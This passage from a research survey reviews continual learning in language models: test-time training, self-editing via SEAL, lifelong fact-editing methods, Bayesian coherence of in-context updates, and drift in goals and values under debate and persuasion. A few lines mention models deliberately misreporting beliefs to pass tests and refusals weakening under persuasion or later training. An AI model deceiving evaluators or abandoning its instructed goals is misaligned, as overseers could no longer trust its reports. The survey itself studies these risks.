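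Full attention keeps a separate record of every token, so the model can look up a detail that seemed unimportant when it first appeared. TTT-E2E has to fit the text into a fixed number of weights, and each gradient step favours changes that improve prediction. A book's style and its characters' names help predict thousands of later tokens, but a random key doesn't help until the model is asked to recall it. Tandon and colleagues regard this loss of detail as part of the design, which aims to use long texts without recalling everything in them.

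An assistant that updates its weights might retain the general subject of a long conversation but lose an account number from the first page. It could also lose an instruction that appears once and doesn't affect the next hundred pages, although these experiments used base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

The model also trains on text it has written, updating its weights whenever its output fills a batch. This resembles the simulated update that Sanati and colleagues use to measure forgetting, but here the update is part of normal operation. To check its effect, Tandon and colleagues had each model read 8,000 tokens of a book and write another 8,000. When scored by a separate language model, Qwen-3-8B, the TTT-E2E continuations were more predictable than those from full attention, and the roughly 20 samples the researchers read seemed reasonable. A model whose beliefs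 are drifting can still write predictable text, so this does not test self-consistency.

### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method whose weight updates last beyond a single text. A language model reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which can be a set of training sentences or a choice of training settings. An ordinary fine-tuning run then applies the self-edit. To save computation, this run adjusts LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights.

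Let $C$ be the new material, $\tau$ a set of questions about it and $s$ the self-edit. The outer loop maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid C)}\Big[r\big(\text{SFT}(\theta, s),\, \tau\big)\Big],$$

where $\text{SFT}(\theta, s)$ denotes the weights after fine-tuning on $s$, and $r$ rewards good answers from the updated model. MAML would send a gradient back through the update. SEAL instead samples several self-edits, tries each one, and trains the model to write more like those that worked.

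In their main experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and short encyclopedia passages. Each self-edit was a list of implications of a passage. After the update, the model had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it again. The outer loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages, with five candidate self-edits per passage.

| Training material | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages together |
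|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Much of the gain came from restating the passage, but learning how to restate it added another seven points in the single-passage test. In a second experiment, the self-edit specified training settings for abstract grid puzzles. After the outer loop, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it. This test was very small, with a model of about 1 billion weights and only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked from those they knew the model could solve with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

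None of these scores involves successive updates. Zweiger and colleagues tested that separately by giving the model eight passages in sequence, each with its own self-edit, and retesting it on all the earlier passages after every update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and say they did not explicitly optimise for retention.

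Like MAML's objective, the reward covers only the current task, so a self-edit gets no less reward for damaging what the model learned from five earlier passages. Limited capacity is a less likely cause of the decline, because the same kind of model learned from 200 passages when it trained on them together. That run mixed the passages, so each kept influencing the weights while the model learned the others.

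Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for getting worse at earlier tasks, but this would take a lot of computation. Testing a single self-edit already takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to fine-tune and evaluate a whole model, and one round of 750 such tests took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. The penalty would add questions from earlier tasks to every test and require keeping those questions.

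### Networks that edit facts

An editor is a small network that predicts how to change a language model's weights so that the model learns a new fact. The outer loop trains the editor on many facts. For each one, it lowers the loss on the desired answer, including when the question is reworded, and penalises changes in the model's responses to unrelated questions. After training, the designer normally freezes the editor, which can then process a new fact quickly.

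The editor works from the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. For one token and one layer, this gradient is the product of two vectors:

$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, u^\top,$$

where $u$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at its output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has almost 17 million weights, but $u$ and $\delta$ together contain only 8,192 numbers. The editor transforms these two vectors into two new ones, and their product is the change to the weights.

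A frozen editor can become less accurate over a long series of edits. It learned which changes to make from the original model's gradients, but each edit changes the model and therefore the gradients that the editor receives next. Suppose the loss for a fact is $\tfrac{1}{2}a(\theta-c)^2$ and the original model has $a = 1$. An editor that subtracts the gradient lands exactly on the solution, $\theta = c$. If earlier edits have raised $a$ to 1.5, the same rule overshoots and ends on the other side of the solution, half as far away as it started. At $a = 2.5$, it ends farther away than it started. Bad edits also distort the model further, which makes the next edit less accurate.

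Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, say that editors such as MEND and MALMEN tend to fail after about 100 edits. The team made 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in 400 batches of 20, and then tested the model on all the edited facts. On ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions, the model gave the new answer 0% of the time with MEND and 9.9% of the time with MALMEN.

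The mismatch is probably only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues also retrained each editor on the current model as edits accumulated, which should have removed much of the mismatch, but MEND stayed at 0% and MALMEN reached only 12.2%. Training on one edit at a time does not reward an editor for preserving earlier edits, even if the editor fits the current model perfectly. The failures also depended on the model and the data. On FEVER, a set of factual claims, MALMEN without retraining scored 94.6% with Gemma-2-9B.

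### Training an editor on whole sequences

Li and colleagues' own method, RLEdit, trains the editor on sequences of edits that accumulate in the model. The editor therefore practises on models that it has already changed. After edit $t$, which produces weights $W_t$ by adding $\Delta_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = -\left[\sum_{i=t-k}^{t} \mu^{\,t-i}\Big(L_i^{\text{edit}}(W_t) + \lambda L_i^{\text{unrelated}}(W_t)\Big) + \eta\,\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2\right].$$

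The sum covers the new fact and the $k$ facts before it, with the factor $\mu$ giving older facts less weight. If $\mu$ were 0.9, a fact from ten edits ago would count about 35% as much as the new one. The last term discourages large changes. The outer loop adds up the rewards over the whole sequence before it adjusts the editor, so RLEdit optimises retention directly, but only for the last $k$ facts.

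After the same 8,000 ZsRE edits, RLEdit gave the new answer 89.4% of the time with Llama-3-8B and 71.1% with Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit, which calculates each change without a trained editor, scored 86.8% and 0%. RLEdit was also faster, taking about 0.2 seconds per fact, including editor training, compared with about 6 seconds for AlphaEdit.

An average over all 8,000 facts can hide the loss of the earliest ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the earliest edits separately in *HiEdit*, and made the test harder by applying one fact at a time. With Llama-3-8B, RLEdit averaged about 80% on original and reworded questions over all the facts, but 70.7% on the earliest ones. With Gemma-2-9B, it averaged about 67% over all the facts and 57.7% on the earliest. Forgetting therefore continued, although most early edits survived. The unedited models already scored 38.3% and 32.4% on these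 early questions, so the edits account for only part of the later scores.

For each fact, Wang and colleagues' alternative chooses half of the eligible layers to change. This raised the score on the earliest edits to 75.2% with Llama and 68.7% with Gemma.

Counting facts can also mislead about how often the weights change. Li and colleagues found no clear loss of general language ability after 3,000 edits, but they made these in 30 batches of 100. In Wang and colleagues' tests of existing methods, performance on most general tasks dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. If those edits were made one at a time, as in their main test, the weights had changed well over a hundred times as often as in Li and colleagues' study. An assistant that learned each user's correction as it arrived would be closer to Wang and colleagues' case.

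### Correcting for a changing model

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deals with the drift more simply. It uses no trained editor, so it is not meta-learning, but it addresses the same mismatch that undermines learned editors.

For each fact, UltraEdit records the input $h$ to a layer and the gradient $v$ at its output, and joins them into one list $z$. It keeps a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every entry over all the edits so far, and rescales the new list:

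$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}.$$

This is lifelong normalisation. UltraEdit then finds the weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert \Delta H - V\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2.$$

$H$ contains the layer's inputs for the new facts, and $V$ contains the output changes specified by the rescaled gradients. The first term makes the edits work, and the second keeps the update small. The formula has an exact solution, so no iterative training is needed.

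Subtracting the running mean matters because many edits push the weights partly in the same direction. If 10,000 updates each have a shared part of length 1 and another part of length 1 in a random direction, the random parts mostly cancel and add up to a length of about 100, while the shared parts add up to 10,000. Removing the shared part leaves mainly what is specific to each fact.

Gu and colleagues tested how much the running statistics matter, using 20,000 ZsRE edits and averaging the results over three models. With the full method, the models gave the new answer 84.5% of the time. With the statistics frozen, this fell to 1.1%, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 41.3% to 0.1%, so the edits had effectively ruined the models. Without normalisation, the models gave the new answer 36.2% of the time, the same as before any edits, so the edits seem to have had almost no effect.

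Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, explain the benefit as a loop. More edits give better estimates of the mean and spread, which lead to smaller and less conflicting updates. These updates change the model slowly enough for the estimates to stay accurate. They found that later edits worked better when the model had already received the earlier ones than when the sequence began halfway through. We would expect the opposite if each edit simply used up some of the model's capacity.

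Ma and colleagues' proof relies on strong assumptions. It requires the facts to be drawn at random from one fixed distribution, and the changes in the gradients' mean and spread to shrink over time. The theorem limits the expected size of each update but does not show that updates shrink, so it does not establish the second condition. For that, they rely on measurements, in which the drift fell quickly and then stayed low. A sudden switch to a different kind of update would be a natural test of the theory's limits.

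They also built StableEdit, which adds a short warm-up to UltraEdit and accounts for correlations between gradient entries. The table shows ZsRE results after 20,000 edits in batches of 100. "New facts" is the share of edited questions that get the new answer, and "unrelated" is accuracy on other questions.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: unrelated | Mistral-7B: new facts | Mistral-7B: unrelated |
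|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 36.8% | 38.9% | 44.5% | 48.1% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| MALMEN | 3.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| RLEdit | 91.1% | 41.4% | 71.6% | 30.7% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 49.5% | 85.3% | 47.4% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 48.2% | 87.4% | 50.3% |

Normalisation alone is evidently not enough for a learned editor. Ma and colleagues list MEND and MALMEN among the methods that use it, yet both failed here. RLEdit also uses it, and its most obvious difference from those two is that it is trained over sequences. The running statistics and the limit on update size were enough for UltraEdit, which has no editor that could become outdated.

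After UltraEdit made 2 million edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer 83.5% of the time on a benchmark that Gu and colleagues built for long sequences of edits, compared with 85.7% after 20,000 edits. On WikiBigEdit, another collection of facts, the score fell from 79.6% after 17,000 edits to 69.0% after 500,000. StableEdit scored 72.4% after the same number of edits.

Comparisons between these methods require some caution. For RLEdit on FEVER with GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, Gu and colleagues report 14.3% and Ma and colleagues report 97.3%. The two groups must have run the method very differently.

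### Did unrelated behaviour stay the same?

Model-editing researchers measure accuracy on unrelated questions, which they call "specificity", to check that edits leave other behaviour unaffected. A high score doesn't quite show this, because the unedited model may have scored much lower. Llama-3-8B answered 27.2% of the unrelated questions in Gu and colleagues' benchmark correctly before any edits, and 68.7% after 20,000 edits with UltraEdit. On FEVER, the score rose from 0.3% to 67.1%.

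An unchanged model would have kept its low score, so the edits changed how the model responds to questions they were not meant to affect. The change raised the score, perhaps because thousands of edits taught the model the expected form of answer. But a model could lose facts it used to know and still finish with a higher score. A better test would take the questions the unedited model got right and count how many the edited model still gets right.

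Tests of general language ability give more reassuring results for moderate numbers of edits. Gu and colleagues found almost no change on four such tests after 20,000 edits with UltraEdit, and Ma and colleagues found broadly stable performance on five tests up to 30,000 edits with the three most successful methods. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat their tests after 2 million edits. These benchmarks measure skills such as judging grammar or recognising paraphrases, so they would not reveal whether a model had stopped refusing requests it used to refuse or had lost its values.

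The evidence covers a narrow range of models and material. Most of the editing experiments used models with 6 to 9 billion weights, though Gu and colleagues also edited one with 27 billion. Nearly all the edits were short factual answers. Li and colleagues did not test whether an edited model can combine several facts. On WikiBigEdit questions that require combining facts, Mistral-7B edited with StableEdit scored 37.2% after 17,000 edits, less than half its score on the edited facts.

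### Rehearsal and its costs

Rehearsing earlier material reduced forgetting in a six-task test in *In-Cell Learning*, where recall of the first task was 19.3% without rehearsal and 84.8% with it. RLEdit does something similar, but only while training its editor. Once in use, the editor receives only new facts and cannot repair old ones.

A language model can also produce its own rehearsal material. Tandon and colleagues propose that a model could train on its own review of earlier batches as it reads. SEAL already generates sentences about each passage, and a system could mix those from old passages into later updates.

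If a model still answers an old question correctly 60% of the time, about 40 of every 100 examples it generates about that question will be wrong, and training on them could strengthen the errors. Generating the examples right after the original update would avoid most of these errors, but the system would then have to store the examples, along with any private details they repeat.

A system that rehearses still has to fit old and new material into the same weights, so how much it can keep also depends on how many of those weights it can change. When Tandon and colleagues let TTT-E2E update only one or three of a model's 24 layers, it fell behind full attention as texts grew longer. With six layers it kept up, and updating twelve brought little further improvement.

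## Are a language model's in-context belief updates coherent?

Tests so far have found that language models' in-context updates are partly coherent. These updates don't change the model's weights, so they can't overwrite earlier learning, but successive predictions may still be inconsistent with one another. When models answer straight away, their predictions often drift as they generate data, change when the same evidence is reordered, and diverge from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence. Models that reason at length or run code do much better, and some have matched the exact Bayesian answer when the prompt supplied all the necessary probabilities. But the probabilities that models state do not fully account for their decisions.

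"Belief" here means only a probability that a model assigns to some text or states in words.

### Coins, bell curves and patients

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data from three simple random processes. The first produced coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. The second produced numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The third produced a list of patients, written out in words, in which 70% of those with a symptom and 30% of those without it had a disease. Each model saw some observations and then continued the sequence one item at a time, usually in 200 separate runs.

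If the martingale property holds, the first and second halves of a continuation should have the same average across many runs. A generated flip should also predict a flip several places later as well as it predicts the next one. The researchers computed both quantities and checked whether they fell within the range a Bayesian model would produce.

When the models saw 50 coin flips and generated 25 more, most stayed within the Bayesian range, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Models failed more often when they generated 100 flips. The largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain this ordering. On the bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on a short continuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

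Long continuations fail more easily because they give a model more chances to go wrong. If it departs from Bayesian prediction with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one departure in $m$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

For $p = 1\%$, this is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore give more weight to failures in short continuations.

The drug company from the earlier example would need to simulate 50 more patients, as many as it has already observed. Running more simulated trials would reduce the random noise in its forecast but not any systematic drift.

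A model could pass the martingale checks and still not be fully Bayesian. On short coin sequences, where the models mostly passed, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as the number of flips grew. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### When the model may expect the data to change

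As the swapped-coin example showed, a coherent Bayesian can also fail the martingale test when the data are not exchangeable. A language model might therefore fail because it reasonably treats the data as changing. This is plausible, since prices, scores and stories in ordinary text usually develop over time.

Falck and colleagues' prompts make this explanation less likely, because the prompts told the models that the observations were independent draws from one distribution. The researchers also shuffled the observations before each continuation. But a model may give the prompt's statement less than full weight, and even a 10% probability on the version with swaps causes a small drift. If the model assigns the other 90% to the two-coin process without swaps, then after one head it predicts heads with probability 0.669 on the next flip and 0.662 on a flip far in the future.

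A fairer test compares forecasts of the same event. In the swapped-coin example, the Bayesian's forecast for the third flip, after one head, is 0.529. A second head would raise it to 0.588 and a tail would lower it to 0.450. Weighted by the chances of those outcomes, the average is

$$0.572 \times 0.588 + 0.428 \times 0.450 = 0.529,$$

so the Bayesian passes. The tester has to ask the model for the first forecast directly. If the model instead generates the second flip many times and the tester averages the resulting forecasts for the third, the two sides agree automatically.

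Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, ran such a test on medical cases with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. They compared a model's risk estimate for a patient with the average of its estimates after it was given one more fact, such as the patient's age group. For example, if the estimate is 60% when the fact is true and 20% when it is false, and the fact is true of half of such patients, the estimate without that information should be 40%. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of an ordinary statistical predictor trained on the true risks, and no model was consistently the best. An assumption that the data are changing can't explain these errors, because the patient and the diagnosis stay the same throughout.

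### Order effects and averages over orders

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data, and measure how much their order effects cost in log loss. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over many orders. Then

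$$\mathbb{E}_g\, D_{\text{KL}}(b \,\|\, q^g) = D_{\text{KL}}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \geq 0.$$

The left side is the average excess loss from using a single order, and $J$ is the part that averaging over orders would remove.

The running average from the earlier coin example shows how large this part can be. Its predictions after heads-tails and tails-heads are 0.375 and 0.625. Both are wrong, but their mean is exactly the Bayesian 0.5, so averaging over the two orders removes the whole excess loss of 0.032 nats.

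Sensitivity to the order of information in the prompt worsened language models' predictions much more on some tasks than on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B eight worked examples in 16 different orders. The probability of the correct answer typically varied by about 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over the orders barely changed accuracy (70.1%, against 69.9% for a single order). When the prompt contained passages of evidence for a factual question, averaging over orders reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

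They also compared the average prediction with exact Bayesian answers for coin flips. After four flips, Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequency of heads. After 256 flips, it was only 0.002 bits from the Bayesian answer, but this is less informative because almost any sensible method gives nearly the same prediction after so many flips.

The order effects come from positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer the position of each token. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without this signal on coin flips, and the models made the same predictions whatever the order of the flips. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example reduced the variation between orders by a factor of about 21 and raised the loss slightly. But when the first example had a special meaning in the task, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

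Engineers therefore can't simply remove a general-purpose model's sensitivity to order. When they know that order is irrelevant, they can average the model's predictions over several orders, though this takes extra computation. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) takes a related approach. It encourages generation that ignores order and filters out generated data that is not Bayesian. Neither method suits a conversation in which a later message corrects an earlier one, because the order of the messages is part of their meaning. Predictions that are Bayesian only when averaged over orders are also little help to a user who sees the answer for one order.

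### Expected and observed updates

Another way to test coherence is to compare a model's update with the probabilities it assigns to the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In one example, the speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

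For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' theorem requires

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}}.$$

The researchers read each of these probabilities from the model's predictions for the relevant words, using a separate prompt each time. The coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected updates over 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and earlier conversation. The theorem holds whether or not the data are exchangeable, so the objection about changing data doesn't apply.

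The table compares a small and a large model from each family. The slope is the average change in the observed update for each unit of expected update, and should be 1.

| Model family | Sizes, in billions of weights | Coherence coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 |
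| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. Larger models' updates therefore followed Bayes' theorem more closely, but they were still too small. If evidence favours one of two equally likely possibilities by four to one, the probability of that possibility should rise from 50% to 80%. With the larger Llama model's slope of 0.457, it would rise to only 65%.

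The coefficient does not detect updates that are consistently too small, so a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The slopes may exaggerate the shortfall, because random errors in the expected updates would flatten the line even if the model had no general tendency to update too little. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shortfall arises partly because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the names.

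Their study covers single updates in models of up to about 15 billion parameters, none trained further after pre-training. They also cite Fluri and colleagues, who found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the trend with size may depend on how researchers measure coherence.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test from random numbers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in a row, with all its earlier answers in the context. Each question had only a few possible answers, so they could read the model's exact probability for each one at every step.

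On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Kim and colleagues suggest that a longer list of past answers gives the model a better summary of its own uncertainty. They reduced the early drift by adding "seed" answers to the prompt, which were independent samples of the model's normal response to the question.

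Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. Suppose a model picks A or B with equal probability and then alternates between them. Averaged over many runs, A and B each have a probability of 50% at every step. But after an A, the model is certain to give B next and A after that, so its forecast depends on how many steps ahead we look. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring drift after particular histories of up to eight answers. They chose these from the most likely histories, so unusual ones remain untested.

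They also fine-tuned the models to reduce drift. If $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the estimated prediction for the answer $k$ steps ahead, their self-consistency loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\Big[H\big(\hat p^{(k_2)},\, \hat p^{(k_1)}\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly the second distribution predicts samples from the first. Training treats the later prediction as fixed and moves the earlier one towards it. This greatly reduced drift in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on three sets of questions, although the training questions came from only one of them.

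The loss contains no term for the right answer, so a model that always gave the same wrong answer would minimise it. Accuracy therefore needs a separate check. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent.

| How the model answered | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, once | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeatedly, no seed answers | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeatedly, five seed answers | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
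| After fine-tuning, five seed answers | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Kim and colleagues describe the stable distribution as the model's true belief. This is hard to accept because, as the second row shows, repeated answers without seeds were 28 points less accurate on CSQA than a single direct answer. The model may have reached a stable distribution partly by copying its earlier answers.

On all three datasets, the model's confidence matched its accuracy better with fine-tuning and five seeds than with direct answers. With one seed, the match was worse on AI2-ARC and CSQA. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift makes a model more consistent with itself but does not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

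### Working out the posterior

The models in these experiments mostly gave their predictions without working through the problem first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how much reasoning and code execution help. They began with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a bettor would accept based on their stated probabilities but that guarantee them a loss. A model that gives a 60% chance to one outcome and 50% to its opposite would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1.

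Across 30 sets of forecasting questions, the researchers checked whether probabilities added up correctly, whether a broader event was at least as likely as a narrower one it included, and whether two wordings of the same event received the same probability. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of check. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. These rates don't measure the size of the errors, since even a one-point difference between two wordings allows a Dutch book.

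Filbry and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a shared representation that persists between chats. Within one chat, the model can make each new probability fit those it has already given. Coherent answers in one chat are therefore weak evidence that the model would give the same probabilities in the next.

They then tested sequences of updates in two settings. In Twenty Questions, a model had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The researchers compared its probabilities after each answer with those implied by its own judgements of the individual answers. In ProteinWorld, it had to identify an invented protein class from measurements. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and the complete statistical model, so there was a right answer that didn't depend on the language model's own judgements.

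When they answered without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially from the Bayesian answers after only a few observations. By the end, they assigned the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent did when it chose its own questions or measurements.

One simple protein problem shows what went wrong. After a single measurement, only two of four equally likely classes remained plausible. The density of the measured value was 0.354 under one and 0.012 under the other, so the first class should get

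$$\frac{0.354}{0.354 + 0.012} \approx 96.7\%.$$

Gemma-4-31B gave it 64.3% without reasoning, which was the right ranking but with far too little confidence, and 96.7% with reasoning. On the simple problems, Gemma with reasoning did as well as the Bayesian agent throughout, although the models often used thousands of extra tokens to recheck correct answers.

In Twenty Questions, reasoning kept Gemma mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The standard of comparison is less reliable here because it treats the answers as independent once the animal is known. Suppose the animal is a bear and one bear in ten is a polar bear. The chance that it is both white and from the Arctic is about 10%, but multiplying the two separate chances gives 1%. A model could therefore differ from this standard and still be coherent.

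The hard protein problems had no exact formula and required simulation. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, that Gemini-2.5-Pro gave in one of them after two observations.

| Protein class | Reference answer | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 37.2 |
| Glycorectin | 21.6 | 0.8 | 45.4 | 21.4 |
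| Luminase | 16.2 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1 | 84.7 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

With reasoning only, the model correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, then reported results from one it could not run. When instructed not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two classes with a combined probability of 42%. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation.

These results show that a model can carry out Bayesian updating when the prompt states the problem in full, but not that it does so by default, when it has to supply the prior and the likelihoods itself. The protein tests also gave the model the original prior and the complete history each time, so it could recalculate from the evidence instead of relying on its previous posterior. This prevents errors from accumulating, but it requires keeping the whole record. A system that carried forward only its latest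 probabilities could never raise one that had reached zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the new evidence.

### Does a stated probability govern decisions?

In Filbry and colleagues' results, Gemma did as well as the Bayesian agent when it also had to choose measurements, which is some evidence that a calculated posterior can be useful for later choices. Yamin and colleagues tested the link between beliefs and decisions more directly. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition, then in a separate chat asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

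If a model's stated probability contains everything that matters for its decision, the decision should provide no further information about the patient. Among patients given a 30% risk, for example, those the model diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the rest. All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed this test, so the decisions reflected some information about the patients that was missing from the stated probabilities.

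The gap was small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by 4.9% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama-4 Scout. Random variation in the stated probabilities may account for part of the gap, because the models gave their probabilities and decisions in separate chats.

Decisions should also shift towards diagnosis as the stated risk rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only one, Llama-4 Scout on children with fever, clearly violated the condition. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily do well on the check with one extra fact, so a model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are incoherent.

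Consistent answers can also hide a change in what the model is tracking. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a version of Twenty Questions in which the model secretly picks the target and answers the questions. If it picks a dog and says that the target is a mammal with four legs, it could internally switch to a horse without contradicting either answer. To detect such switches, the experimenters probe the model's probabilities for each possible target after every turn.

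Testing a model's decisions as well as its stated probabilities reveals some mismatches, but Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests.

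## Do goals and values survive repeated adaptation?

A language model's goals and values survive some kinds of adaptation much better than others. Recent models mostly keep the goal in their instructions when messages pressure them to abandon it, but many drop it, or only partly pursue it, if the context contains a record of an agent doing something else. Their stated opinions also change after a debate or a long text. Later training on the weights can unintentionally weaken refusals, and there is still only limited evidence that special training can prevent this. Complete resistance to change would also be a fault, because mistaken goals could not be corrected.

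### Opinions before and after a task

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's opinions change as its context fills up. They asked a model a question, had it complete a task, and then asked the question again with the task still in the context.

For moral dilemmas and safety questions, the model talked with another model. In debates, the two argued for opposite answers. In persuasion, one spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. For 51 political questions, the model either read up to 80,000 words of a text, such as Marx's *Capital* or Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, or researched the text on the web.

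The researchers measured stated belief by making the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, they gave it a decision that implied a position. In one test, the model staffed a simulated border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. Another language model then judged which side the decision supported.

The table shows how often each model changed sides, in per cent, with stated belief first and behaviour second. The persuasion column is for arguments based on facts.

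| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
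| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

A model's stated beliefs and its actions can change by different amounts. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated beliefs, while GPT-5 did the opposite. During persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. Doing research changed stated beliefs less than reading did, probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts.

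The high rates for debate and persuasion don't apply to ordinary questions, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the two models disagreed. On the safety questions, one model had agreed to a request and the other had refused it. Claude often refused, and the researchers think this helped it convince its partner that the request might be harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes of side may therefore have been towards more caution rather than weaker safeguards.

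### Random changes, good reasons and drift

A model may also give a different answer simply because someone asks it twice. Suppose it chooses side A with probability $p$ every time, whatever the context. Two answers then differ with probability

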